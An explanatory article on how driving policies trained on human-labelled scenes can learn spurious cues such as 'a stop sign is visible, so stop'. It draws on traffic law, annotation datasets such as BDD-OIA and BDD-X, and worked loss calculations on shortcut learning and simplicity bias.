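# Spurious cues in driving policies learned from human-labelled scenes

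## Stopping rules, labelled scenes and shortcuts

A driving policy is the part of an automated driving system that turns sensor data into a driving action or a planned path. Developers commonly build driving policies with machine learning. They collect road scenes, pair each scene with the right response, and train a model on the pairs. The model can give the right response for a reason only loosely connected with the traffic rule. Stop signs are convenient for studying this fault because the law on them is short and fairly exact.

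Suppose a car is travelling along a main road that has no sign or signal of its own. A side road joins from the right at an acute angle, so the stop sign for drivers on the side road is partly visible from the main road. The sign does not apply to the car, and a human driver would carry on. A policy that has learned to stop whenever a stop sign is in view brakes unnecessarily, and the driver behind has no reason to expect it. This junction is a constructed example. No known study isolates this fault in a deployed policy, so the evidence for it comes from experiments on closely related problems.

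### The legal rule

A rule for stop signs has to specify which drivers must obey the sign, where they must stop and when they may go on. The 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* covers the first point in general terms. A sign applies to the drivers it is meant for, and the authorities may limit it to certain lanes. The convention requires drivers who meet a STOP sign at an intersection to stop before entering and give way to vehicles on the road they are approaching.

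In the United States, a stop sign applies to a particular approach, meaning one of the arms of road that lead into the intersection. The national sign manual, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA)'s *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), places the sign on the near side of the intersection, to the right of "the approach to which it applies". At many intersections, only the minor road has stop signs, and traffic on the major road drives through without stopping. At an all-way stop, every approach has a stop sign with an ALL-WAY plaque underneath. A *governing sign* is a stop sign that applies to the car in question, as opposed to one that is merely visible in the scene.

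*Section 22450* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) requires the driver to stop at the limit line if the road has one, otherwise before the crosswalk on the near side, and if there is neither, at the entrance to the intersecting roadway. The signpost is not one of these stopping points. *Section 377* of the California Vehicle Code (2011) defines a limit line as a solid white line 12 to 24 inches wide across all or part of the road. FHWA advises against putting the sign more than 50 feet (about 15 metres) from the edge of the crossed road, but even within that distance a car can stop beside the post and be well short of the place where its driver can see crossing traffic.

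*Section 21802* of the California Vehicle Code covers when a driver may proceed from a stop sign. After stopping, the driver must yield to vehicles that have approached from another highway, or that are close enough to be an immediate hazard, until it is reasonably safe to proceed. Once the driver has yielded and starts moving, other approaching traffic must yield to them. The section does not apply at all-way stops, where other rules decide priority.

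Together, these provisions give the *intended rule*, which specifies when the car should act, according to traffic law or the designers. If a sign governs the car's approach and the movement it is about to make, and the car has not yet stopped for that sign, it must stop at the legal stopping point and wait until its duty to yield has ended.

### What a picture of the sign leaves out

A cropped photograph of a red octagon contains almost none of this. A full camera frame contains more, though still not everything.

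The direction the sign faces can usually be worked out from the frame, with some effort. In its leaflet *Stop Sign Placement*, Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT) calls for the sign to stand at a right angle to approaching traffic. For roads that meet at an acute angle, FHWA advises crews to turn or shield the sign so that other traffic cannot read it. The manual classes this advice as guidance rather than a mandatory standard, so the junction described above can exist without breaching one.

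A driver with a green light can have a stop sign in plain view that applies only to other traffic. FHWA generally forbids stop signs alongside signals because contradictory commands could confuse drivers, but it makes exceptions. One is for a minor street or driveway that opens into or next to the signal-controlled area and has very little conflicting traffic. Another is for a turning lane that is separated by an island and not controlled by the signal.

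Sometimes the correct action depends on a fact that the scene does not show. The American manual allows an EXCEPT RIGHT TURN plaque below a stop sign where an engineering study supports it. A car going straight must then stop, while a car turning right need not, even if both have the same position and view. The camera does not record the planned route. A single frame also does not show whether the car has already stopped. Once a car waiting at the line has satisfied the rule, the correct action changes from waiting to going, though the picture may hardly change.

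The word STOP can appear where no one has to stop. Under the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, the advance warning for a stop sign is a give-way sign with a panel beneath it showing the "STOP" symbol and a distance. The duty to stop applies at the junction, further along the road.

It helps to separate recognising a sign from deciding how to respond to it. Recognition determines whether and where a stop sign appears in the image. Deciding how to respond also requires information about the road layout, the route, the car's recent motion and the other traffic. At a slanting side road, a perfect recogniser correctly reports the side road's stop sign, but the policy can still be wrong to brake. Better recognition alone would not fix that error and might make it more frequent, because the system would detect more signs on side roads.

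Road authorities have begun to take an interest in the link between signs and roads. California's 2026 sign manual includes *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices*, a chapter on automated vehicles by the state's transport department, Caltrans. It recommends that agencies wishing to help these vehicles consider clearly associating each sign with the lane or road it applies to, for example where parallel roads have different speed limits. The recommendation is optional and concerns signs in general.

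### Learning from labelled scenes

The usual way to teach a model any of this is supervised learning. The developer assembles a training set of examples, each consisting of an input *x*, such as a camera image, and a target *y*, the answer the model ought to give. The model is a mathematical function *f* with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. For each example it produces an output *f*(*x*), and a loss function scores how far that output lies from *y*. Training alters the parameters, a little at a time, to bring down the average loss:

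average loss = (1/*n*) × the sum of loss(*f*(*x*), *y*) over all *n* examples

Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) call this classical setting empirical risk minimisation in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. The formula contains the input and the answer but no term for why the answer is right, so two models that give the same outputs on the training set get the same score, whatever their outputs depend on.

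In driving, the targets come in three main kinds, and each supplies different information about the slanting junction.

The first kind is a tag on an object. An annotator draws a box around the sign and chooses "stop sign" from a list. The tag is correct at the slanting junction, and it would also be correct on a governing sign. The two cases look the same in the record unless the labelling scheme has a separate field for the road or lane that a sign controls.

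An annotator can also tag the action, and sometimes the reason for it. The annotator looks at a frame or a short clip and marks what the car may or should do, such as "stop" or "go forward", and may add "red light" or "traffic sign" as the reason. A tag for the action is an *action label*. A tag for something in the scene or for a reason to act is a *concept label*, so the box marked "stop sign" is also a concept label. At the slanting junction, the right action label is "go forward". How much of the intended rule reaches the model depends partly on how annotators choose these tags and what the labelling form lets them express.

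The third kind of target is recorded human driving, which needs no annotator. The vehicle logs its driver's steering, braking and path, and the log serves as the training target. This is imitation learning, a form of supervised learning in which the target is what a human or expert driver did. On the main road, the log shows a car holding its speed past the side road. At a governing sign, it shows a car slowing to a halt and then moving off. The log doesn't record why the driver slowed down, so a model trained on it can learn to brake in response to something that accompanied the braking but didn't cause it.

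### Cues, shortcuts and conflict cases

A *cue* is any feature of the input that a model uses to choose an action. A *spurious cue* is correlated with the correct action in the training data but does not determine the correct action under the intended rule. A model that relies on a spurious cue has learned a *shortcut*, a decision procedure that works only when the cue leads to the same action as the intended rule.

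The classic example of this is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading small changes in the posture and face of the questioner, whether that was his trainer or someone else. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

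*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) lists the "Clever Hans effect" among several older names for what it calls shortcut learning. The paper describes decision rules as nested sets. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also succeed on new examples from the same source. This smaller group contains both the intended solution and the shortcuts, which diverge only on data that differ systematically from the training set.

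Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a simple network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People use shape, but the network used position, and it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters changed the arrangement so that position no longer predicted the shape, its performance fell to random guessing. The network could not have learned from the training pictures which rule people had in mind, because position and shape always agreed there. The model's design also matters. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors all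 over an image, could not have taken this particular shortcut.

For the stop sign, *conflict cases* separate the rules. These are scenes in which following the cue and following the intended rule lead to different actions. If we ignore other reasons to stop, such as pedestrians or red lights, there are four possibilities.

| | Rule requires a stop | Rule does not require a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign in view | A governing sign is ahead and the car has not yet stopped | Conflict: the sign faces the side road, or the car has stopped and the way is clear |
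| No stop sign in view | Conflict: a lorry hides the governing sign in this frame | Open road |

The policy brakes needlessly for the side-road sign or, once stopped, fails to set off again. When the sign is hidden, it drives into a junction where it should have stopped.

### Incidental and partial cues

Some spurious cues have nothing to do with the task, and nobody would defend them as grounds for a decision once they were pointed out. If a large billboard stood just before a stop-controlled junction and the recording cars passed it many times, a model could learn to brake at the billboard. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine. A model for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to identify the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's rate of pneumonia. It did well on scans from the hospitals it was trained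 on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

A stop sign, by contrast, is a proper part of the intended rule, and a policy that ignored it would be dangerous. The mistake is to treat this part as the whole rule. A closer parallel is the finding, also in Geirhos and colleagues, that image classifiers rely heavily on surface texture. They classify a picture of a cat overlaid with elephant skin as "elephant". Texture is one of the attributes by which we recognise a cat, but the classifier almost equates it with the animal and neglects the shape.

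Some formal definitions exclude this partial kind of cue. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, though it occurs alongside the label in the training set and can also occur with other labels. The billboard fits this definition. The visible stop sign fits only the last part, since it appears both in scenes where the car must stop and in scenes where it need not. It is an excellent predictor and would remain a good one in most towns. The broader definition given above covers both cues, because it depends on whether the cue settles what the rule requires.

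A partial cue is hard to notice partly because it is so often right. Suppose a test set has 10,000 scenes, and a stop sign is visible in 1,000 of them. The car must stop in 970 of those, but not in the other 30 or in any of the 9,000 scenes without a sign. A procedure that stops the car whenever a sign is visible is correct in 9,970 scenes, or 99.7 per cent, and all its errors are in the 30 scenes where a sign is visible but the car need not stop. If the training scenes have the same proportions, these errors look like a few unrelated failures.

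Good road engineering probably adds to the difficulty. When crews turn or shield a sign so that only the drivers who must obey it can read it, a visible sign becomes more likely to apply to the driver who sees it. This is plainly better for human drivers, and it spares an automated car some cases where a visible sign doesn't apply to it. But it also leaves few scenes in ordinary driving from which a model could learn the difference between visible and applicable signs, or in which a tester could catch a model that confuses them. An engineer who investigates why the car braked will find a real stop sign in the image, which will seem a good reason to brake unless someone checks which road the sign faces.

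## What annotators record when they tag a driving scene

A model is trained only on the images and their tags, so what it can learn about stopping depends on which fields the labelling form included and how annotators filled them in.

BDD-OIA is a public dataset of busy street scenes that people tagged with the actions open to a car and reasons for them. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* to train networks that predict an action and explain it. More recently, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested a new training method on it in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and Hosseini Azad, Baradaran Shokouhi and colleagues (2026) used it for the network they describe in *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving*.

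### The making of BDD-OIA

Xu and colleagues took their footage from BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 dashcam videos. They wanted scenes that call for a decision, because for much of any drive the car just keeps going. They therefore kept only clips with at least five pedestrians or bicycle riders and more than five vehicles. This left 22,924 five-second clips, whose images contain 8.0 pedestrians on average, compared with 1.2 in BDD100K. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then tagged the clips.

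This filter probably removes many of the scenes where a stop sign is the only reason to stop. It excludes side roads with a stop sign and no traffic, where that is most likely to be the case. In a crowded scene, the driver may also be stopping for a queue or a person on the crossing.

The form offered four actions: move forward, stop or slow down, go left and go right. Turning and changing lanes share a tag because BDD100K contains few turns. Workers could tick several actions for one clip, since a car that has to stop behind an obstacle may also be free to change lanes. The form also offered 21 reasons. Three are for going forward (a green light, traffic to follow, a clear road), and six are for stopping (a traffic light, a traffic sign, a car, a person, a rider or another obstacle). The other twelve are reasons that concern going left or right, such as a solid line or a missing lane on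 that side.

Each clip has four binary labels for actions and 21 for reasons. The labels don't show which reason goes with which action, so Hosseini Azad and colleagues had to work out which combinations make sense. They found 33, and they suggest that future datasets tag actions and reasons in pairs.

Two features of this design matter especially for stop signs. "Stop/slow down" is a single tag, so a car that rolls through the junction at walking pace gets the same label as one that halts at the line, though only the second obeys the law. The workers tagged five-second clips, but Xu and colleagues trained their network on only the final frame of each, so its input excludes the motion leading up to that frame. They used 16,082 images for training, 2,270 for validation and 4,572 for testing.

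Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that a single frame may not explain its tag. Two of their example frames are tagged with a rider as the reason for stopping. In one, the rider is in front of the car. In the other, the rider has already moved well away, and the reason for the tag would be clear only from the earlier frames. The same problem arises with a car waiting at a stop line.

### What "traffic sign" leaves out

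When a stop sign makes the car stop, the worker ticks a box labelled "traffic sign", the same box used for a give-way sign. The form has no place to record which road or lane the sign controls, where the car must stop, or whether it has already stopped, even if the worker considered all of this.

It is also hard to tell how often workers ticked the box, because the two published lists of counts have the same six numbers for the reasons to stop but attach them to different names.

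| Reason for stopping | Xu and colleagues | Hosseini Azad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | 5,381 | 5,255 |
| Traffic sign | 1,539 | 455 |
| Obstacle: car | 233 | 5,381 |
| Obstacle: person | 163 | 1,539 |
| Obstacle: rider | 5,255 | 233 |
| Obstacle: other | 455 | 163 |

The second list is more believable because, according to the first, riders stopped the car in 5,255 scenes and other cars did so in only 233, even though the images contain almost twelve vehicles on average. Andolfi and Giunchiglia nevertheless use the first list's names in their own counts for the training frames, with 3,703 riders and 171 cars. Only a check against the original label file would show which list is right. Without one, the number of "traffic sign" clips could be 1,539 (6.7 per cent of the dataset) or 455 (2.0 per cent). If the second list is right, a researcher who used the first to select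 "traffic sign" scenes would get scenes in which a person blocked the way.

Traffic signs are rare on either count, and only some of them can be stop signs. They are even rarer in nu-AR, a set of 1,502 images from another driving dataset, nuScenes, labelled with the same four actions and 21 reasons. Hosseini Azad and colleagues count 346 nu-AR images with a traffic light as the reason and two with a traffic sign.

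### Presence, cause and action

A concept label such as "pedestrian" can mean that a pedestrian is in the picture, or that a pedestrian made the car stop. BDD-OIA uses the second meaning, which makes some of its labels look odd. Andolfi and Giunchiglia show two frames in which people are crossing the street in front of the car. In one, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the annotator ticked "pedestrian". The other also has a red light, and the annotator attributed the stop to the light and left "pedestrian" blank.

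For a network that learns to predict the tags, the second frame is an example of "no pedestrian", even though pedestrians are in plain view. The annotator's choice of tags is also debatable, because the form allowed several reasons and the car would have had to wait for the people in the road even if the light had been green.

The table below applies the distinction to stop signs. The scenes are invented, and the entries assume an annotator who knows the intended rule and applies it correctly.

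| Scene | Presence tag: is a stop sign visible? | Cause tag: did a sign make the car stop? | Action label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing sign ahead, nothing else in the way | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| Side road's sign visible from a clear main road | Yes | No | Move forward |
| Governing sign ahead, people on the crossing | Yes | Depends on the annotator | Stop |
| Car has halted at its sign and the way is clear | Yes | No | Move forward |

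The presence tag is the same in every row. The cause tag is more informative, because an annotator who leaves it blank on the main road has in effect judged that the sign does not apply to the car. But the record doesn't include the reasons for that judgement, such as the angle of the sign or the car having already stopped, so the network has to find some feature of the image that separates ticked scenes from unticked ones.

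The cause tag also makes conflict cases hard to find. A blank under "traffic sign" could mean that no sign was visible or that a visible sign was irrelevant. Nobody can tell from these tags alone how many scenes had a visible stop sign that did not apply.

Cause tags can also make a rule look better than it is. Andolfi and Giunchiglia work with systems that feed recognised concepts into written rules, such as "a person or a red light implies stop". If "person" means "person who made the car stop", the rule is true by definition, but if it means "person in view", the rule fails whenever someone is standing on the pavement. A rule that a stop sign implies stopping depends on the meaning of its tag in the same way.

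Some BDD-OIA images carry both the "move forward" and "stop" action labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia treat these labels as mutually exclusive and attribute the overlap to the noise usual in large hand-labelled datasets. Simple error may well explain most of these cases, but in others the worker may have chosen both labels because both applied. A car creeping along in a queue is both slowing down and moving forward, and a car that halts at a stop sign and sets off again within five seconds has both stopped and moved forward. A worker using a form with no field for time cannot record which action came first.

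Other tags are plainly wrong. Hosseini Azad and colleagues show a scene tagged "turn right" where there is snow, a pavement and a person on the right, and no lane to turn into. They picked such examples by hand and give no error rate. They plan to relabel the dataset.

Action labels can also come from the car's own motion sensors instead of annotators. Xu and colleagues tried this with 11,236 training images from BDD100K, which yielded 6,773 images of going forward, 4,258 of stopping, 111 of going left and 94 of going right. A network trained on these labels rarely got the left and right actions correct. Xu and colleagues explain that a recorded action mostly reflects what the driver wanted. Going forward shows only that the driver wanted to and that nothing forced them to stop.

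If a law-abiding driver passes a visible stop sign without slowing, that shows the sign did not apply. A recorded stop is less informative because it doesn't include the driver's reason for stopping.

### Whether tagged reasons teach causes

Xu and colleagues argue that reasons are a richer form of teaching than actions alone. A network that learns only "slow down" must discover by itself which of the many things in the scene mattered. If the label adds that the light is red, they argue, the network is exposed to the causal link between the two. They build this into the training loss:

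L = L_A + λL_E

L_A is the sum of the errors on the four actions, L_E is the sum of the errors on the 21 reasons, and λ sets how much the reasons count. Each error is a binary cross-entropy. For a tag *y*, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and a predicted probability *p* that it is present, the error is −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]. The error is close to zero when the network gives the correct answer a probability near 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

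The network learns only from the actions when λ is 0, and an error on a reason counts as much as an error on an action when λ is 1. Xu and colleagues compared the two settings by F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of predicted tags that are correct with the share of true tags that the network finds. The overall action score rose from 0.675 with λ at 0 to 0.734 with λ at 1. Intermediate values of λ gave intermediate scores.

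The tags clearly helped this network, but it is less clear that they did so by teaching it causes. Most of the improvement was in going left, where the score rose from 0.419 to 0.630, while "stop/slow down" rose only from 0.758 to 0.781. Xu and colleagues note that actions with fewer examples gained more, and suggest that the reasons act there as regularisation, keeping the network from fitting accidents of a small sample. Extra labels could do that without conveying anything about cause and effect. The network was also poor at predicting the reasons, with an overall F1 of 0.422.

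The gain nearly disappears in the network built by Hosseini Azad and colleagues. Its overall action score was 0.713 without reasons and 0.710 with reasons and actions weighted equally, while the average over the four actions rose slightly, from 0.698 to 0.707. The gain is possibly smaller because this network started with weights from a model already trained to divide street scenes into their parts, so it had less to learn from being told which objects matter. Neither comparison includes how much the scores vary between repeated training runs, so a difference of one point is hard to interpret.

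The loss does not require the predicted action to depend on the predicted reason. L_A and L_E are separate sums, so a network can make both small by predicting "traffic sign" from one set of features and "stop" from another. In the network of Hosseini Azad and colleagues, the part that predicts reasons instead takes the predicted actions as input.

Saying that a sign caused a stop normally means that the car would have carried on without the sign. A dataset could show this with two scenes that differ only in the sign, each labelled with its correct action. BDD-OIA instead provides one scene, one set of actions and an annotator's opinion about the reason. In the frame with pedestrians and a red light, that opinion does not fit even the normal meaning of "caused", because the car would still have waited for the pedestrians without the light.

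Reason tags should still rule out some shortcuts, or at least make them less likely. If a network that might otherwise learn to brake at a billboard must also report "traffic sign", it needs features that respond to signs, and it may then use those features to choose its action too. The tag helps much less when the spurious cue is the visible stop sign, since it directs the network to the same object the shortcut relies on. Only scenes with a visible sign and a blank "traffic sign" tag would teach the network to distinguish a sign that is merely visible from one that is a reason to brake, and the dataset has no tag that shows how many of those scenes it contains.

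### Reasons from observers and reasons from drivers

Free text avoids some of the limits of a fixed list. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues describe BDD-X, a dataset of written reasons for drivers' actions in 6,984 dashcam videos, which cover over 77 hours of driving. They asked Mechanical Turk workers who knew American driving rules to imagine themselves as driving instructors. For each action, the worker marked when it started and ended, then wrote what the driver did in one box and why in another. The reasons can be quite specific. For example, one worker explains that the car is waiting for an oncoming car to pass.

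Signs are uncommon here as well. In more than 26,000 explanations, the word "sign" in its various forms occurs 984 times and "light" 6,116 times. "Pedestrian" occurs 649 times, and no word for a cyclist is among the thirty most frequent. The selection of clips differs from that in BDD-OIA, but these counts add to the doubt about a list in which riders cause half of all stops.

The workers had not driven the cars, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the workers' explanations are post-hoc rationalisations, meaning justifications supplied after the event. They defend the explanations by arguing that visible evidence usually points to the typical cause. For example, they say a turn-right sign explains why the driver turned right, even though nobody knows what the driver was thinking.

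Annotators often reasonably infer a driver's reason from what is visible in the scene, but this can also put a spurious cue into the labels before training begins. For example, a worker watches a car slow down near a stop sign and writes that it slowed because of the sign. The label links the sign to the slowing even if the driver was slowing for a child near the kerb, or if the sign faced the side road. This mistake is easiest to make in the scenes where an independent judgement would be most useful.

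Kim and colleagues measured agreement between workers by having two people separately annotate each of 998 videos. Their counts of actions differed by less than three in 72 per cent of the videos, which is a loose standard because a typical video contains three or four actions. The stretches of time they marked overlapped fairly well, with the shared time averaging 63 per cent of the combined span.

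The CIDEr metric compares the wording of two texts by how far they share the same phrases, with more weight on unusual ones. Where annotators' marked times overlapped enough, their descriptions of the action scored 142.60 and their reasons 97.49, against 39.40 and 28.39 for randomly chosen texts. So annotators agree on reasons well beyond chance, though less closely than on actions.

A further comparison shows how much of that agreement comes from the action alone. In 165 clips, both workers described the action in identical words, and their reasons scored 200.72. When Kim and colleagues replaced one reason with a reason from a different video that had the same action description, the score was 136.72. Someone who knows only that a car stopped can guess "because the light is red" and will often match. The extra agreement between workers who saw the same video suggests that they were responding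 to the scene, but it doesn't establish that they were right, since two workers who make the same assumption about a stop sign will also agree.

A driver can report things that someone watching the film cannot know, such as the intended route or a hazard noticed early. Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022), in *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, recorded an advanced driving instructor who explained his decisions while driving a research vehicle in London. They analysed three one-hour videos with 87 stops and 60 lane changes. The instructor usually said what he had observed, then what he planned to do, sometimes with the road rule behind it, and added general remarks after the manoeuvre.

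He also made counterfactual comments, which a reason tag lacks. He explained at one point that going around a bus would have left him stuck behind another vehicle. Later he said that in a small sports car he might have gone through a gap that he would not try in the large vehicle he was driving. Such comments identify factors that could have changed the decision, and a dashcam image would not show one of them, the size of the car carrying the camera.

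Spoken commentary is still an indirect record of thought. The instructor selected the observations he found most relevant, and he sometimes announced a plan only during or after the manoeuvre, when he too could have been rationalising. The recordings come from one expert in one city. He stopped most often for traffic lights, people crossing and standing queues, so the recordings contain little material on how a driver decides whether a stop sign applies.

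## How training comes to favour a cue over the rule

Training lowers the average loss over a whole dataset, so a distinction that matters in only a few scenes has little effect on the result. The invented example below quantifies that effect and, unlike the earlier count of 10,000 test scenes, includes governing signs that the camera cannot see.

Suppose a developer collects 10,000 junction scenes in which a stop sign is the only possible reason to stop. To begin with, all the action labels are correct.

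| Scene | Number | Correct action | "Sign visible, so stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible sign that governs the car | 1,900 | Stop | Right |
| Visible sign that does not govern the car | 40 | Go | Wrong |
| Governing sign hidden from the camera | 60 | Stop | Wrong |
| Neither | 8,000 | Go | Right |

The car must stop in 1,960 scenes. The procedure "sign visible, so stop" gives the right action in 9,900 scenes (99.0 per cent) and fails only in the 100 conflict cases.

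### How far the cue lowers the loss

For one scene, the cross-entropy error is −ln *p* nats, with *p* the model's probability for the correct action. A model that ignores the image has to give every scene the same probability of "stop", and it does best with 0.196, the share of scenes in which the car must stop. Its average error is

−(0.196 × ln 0.196 + 0.804 × ln 0.804) = 0.495 nats

A model that checks only whether a sign is visible can use two probabilities. The best ones are 1,900/1,940, or 0.979, when a sign is visible and 60/8,060, or 0.007, when none is. The average error is then 0.100 nats in the scenes with a visible sign and 0.044 in the others. Weighted by how common the scenes are, that comes to

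0.194 × 0.100 + 0.806 × 0.044 = 0.055 nats

A model that applied the whole rule without error would have zero loss, so the cue alone achieves 0.440 nats of the possible 0.495-nat reduction, or about 89 per cent.

The conflict cases make up 1 per cent of the scenes but 82 per cent of the remaining loss. The loss is 3.88 nats on each of the 40 signs for other roads and 4.90 on each of the 60 hidden signs, but no more than about 0.02 on any other scene. Training therefore does push the model to treat the conflict cases differently. But they are the only scenes in which the rest of the rule changes the correct action, and they pose two unrelated problems. In 40 of them the model has to work out which road the sign faces, and in the other 60 it has to infer the hidden sign from other evidence, perhaps a stop line. If those 60 images contain no such evidence, no model can solve them from the image,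 and the loss can fall by only another 0.019 nats.

Labelling errors make the conflict cases harder to learn. If annotators get 1 per cent of the tags wrong at random, the dataset contains about 100 wrong tags, as many as there are conflict cases. Of the scenes tagged "go" despite a visible sign, about 40 are then tagged correctly and 19 by mistake. Of those tagged "stop" with no visible sign, about 59 are tagged correctly and 80 by mistake. A model that treated all these tags as errors would be right about many of them.

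A large network can also reduce the remaining loss without learning the rule. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, that models with very many parameters may memorise the training examples that lack the shortcut instead of learning the relevant features. Such a network could memorise the 40 exceptions by recognising their hedges and shopfronts. Its training loss would be close to zero, but it would still brake at the next slanting side road.

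### Why a similar test set does not reveal the shortcut

Now suppose the developer moves the policy that follows the cue, unchanged, to a district with many slanting junctions. The cue and the rule disagree more often there, because 400 of every 1,000 visible signs face another road. The policy stops wrongly in those 400 cases, so its accuracy in scenes with a visible sign falls from 97.9 per cent in the training data to 60 per cent. If it still gives "stop" a probability of 0.979, its average error in these scenes is 1.57 nats, more than twice the 0.69 nats it would get by always giving "stop" a probability of 0.5.

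Developers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as the training data. The test set therefore has roughly the same proportions as the training set, and a policy that uses the cue again scores about 99 per cent. A policy that applied the whole rule but misread 1 per cent of scenes at random would get the same score. In the new district, the policy using the rule would be right in about 990 of 1,000 scenes with a visible sign, and the policy using the cue in 600. In the example from Geirhos and colleagues, the network that told stars from moons by position passed its first test because position also matched shape in the test images.

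The errors can be found in the test results by sorting the examples into the right groups. Ye and colleagues describe worst-group error, which is the highest average error among groups of examples that share a label and a spurious attribute. In the example, one group consists of the 40 scenes with a visible sign and the label "go", and a policy that follows the cue gets all of them wrong. To form this group, the developer needs a tag for whether a sign is visible, which BDD-OIA lacks. The group is also small, so a test set of 1,000 scenes would contain about four such cases, too few for a reliable error rate.

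Collecting more scenes in the same proportions doesn't change these figures. In a million scenes the cue is wrong 10,000 times, so its accuracy is still 99.0 per cent and its average loss is still 0.055 nats. Geirhos and colleagues argue that shortcut opportunities persist even when a dataset grows by several orders of magnitude, because many of them come from regularities in the world. Cows usually stand on grass, so a larger collection of cow photographs also contains more grass. Networks trained on such collections have failed to recognise cows on beaches. Steinmann and colleagues call such correlations "world-induced", as opposed to those created by the way people gathered the sample. The link between visible and governing signs is largely world-induced, since road crews put up signs for the drivers who have to obey them.

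A larger dataset contains more exceptions, so a model that could not learn to tell signs for other roads from signs for its own with 40 examples may learn to with 4,000. Whether it does depends partly on how hard the distinction is to learn.

### Simple features first

The loss calculation explains why a model can do well with the cue, but not why it would learn the cue before the rule. A network could in principle start with the full rule, which combines whether a sign is visible, which way it faces and whether the car has stopped. In experiments, though, networks tend to learn simpler functions first, which researchers call simplicity bias.

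*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined pairs of pictures into single images. One class combined a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, and the other combined a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to identify the class. The networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph did not change their answers. Larger networks, combinations of several networks, and networks trained to resist small malicious changes to the image all did the same.

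Other work suggests that networks also learn simpler functions before more complex ones. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting parameters a small batch of examples at a time, first learn a linear function and then increasingly complex ones. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), larger networks often do this too, and deep transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, typically learn interactions among a few features before interactions that involve more. By analogy, "a sign is visible" involves one feature, while the stopping rule combines at least three.

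In the digit experiment, both halves of the image predicted the class perfectly, whereas in the junction example the rule predicts the action slightly better than the cue does. Training can still favour the less predictive feature. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) cites research in which models favoured easy linear features over difficult nonlinear ones that had more predictive power. Ye and colleagues add that a high learning rate, which means large adjustments at each step, favours simple patterns that many examples share, while a low one makes it easier to learn complex patterns and to memorise.

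*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, by Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), offers a theory of when a model should give up the simple feature. It treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the model itself and the corrections needed where its predictions fall short:

total cost = L(*p*) + *N* × D(*p*)

L(*p*) is the number of bits needed to describe the model *p*, *N* is the number of examples, and D(*p*) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the model's predictions are imperfect. For a given model, L(*p*) is fixed, while *N*D(*p*) grows with the dataset. Their sum is therefore smallest for a simple but imperfect model when data are scarce, and for a complex but accurate one when data are plentiful.

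For the junction cue, D is 0.079 bits per scene (the 0.055 nats given above). Using the cue instead of the rule therefore adds about 790 bits for 10,000 scenes and 79,000 bits for a million. If the full rule takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the cue, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cue gives the shorter total description up to about 63,000 scenes, and the rule does beyond that. If the hidden signs leave no trace in the images, only the 40 signs for other roads count, and the crossover rises to about 178,000 scenes. A larger share of conflict cases would lower the crossover, which is one reason to change the mix of scenes as well as their number.

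Marty and colleagues also predict that more data can do harm. Beyond some point, a learner may add complicated cues peculiar to the places in its training data, because they improve its predictions slightly. A driving policy might start to recognise individual junctions. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple spurious cue, and a small pattern at the edge of the image was a complicated one. They report that the features the networks relied on changed with the size of the dataset, as the theory predicted. This supports the theory in a setting where the experimenters controlled every feature, but nobody can yet measure how many bits a stopping rule takes up in a driving policy.

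### Limits of the tendency

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that researchers define simplicity in several ways that are not equivalent. One definition concerns how fast a function's output changes with its input, and others concern its sensitivity or its geometry. It is therefore hard to predict which of two features will be simpler for a particular network. A driving policy often includes an image network already trained on other pictures. If that network represents the direction of a sign as clearly as its presence, the cue may have little advantage in simplicity.

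Researchers also disagree about where the tendency to favour simple functions comes from. The usual explanation is the training process or the architecture, but *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* cites evidence that networks with random weights already have this tendency before any training. If that is right, changing the training procedure alone may not remove it.

A preference for simple functions can also help. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites experiments in which strengthening this preference improved performance on image tasks. Without it, a policy could fit the 10,000 scenes in countless complicated ways, most of which would be useless on a new street. The preference causes trouble here because the simplest procedure that fits the scenes differs from the one the law requires.

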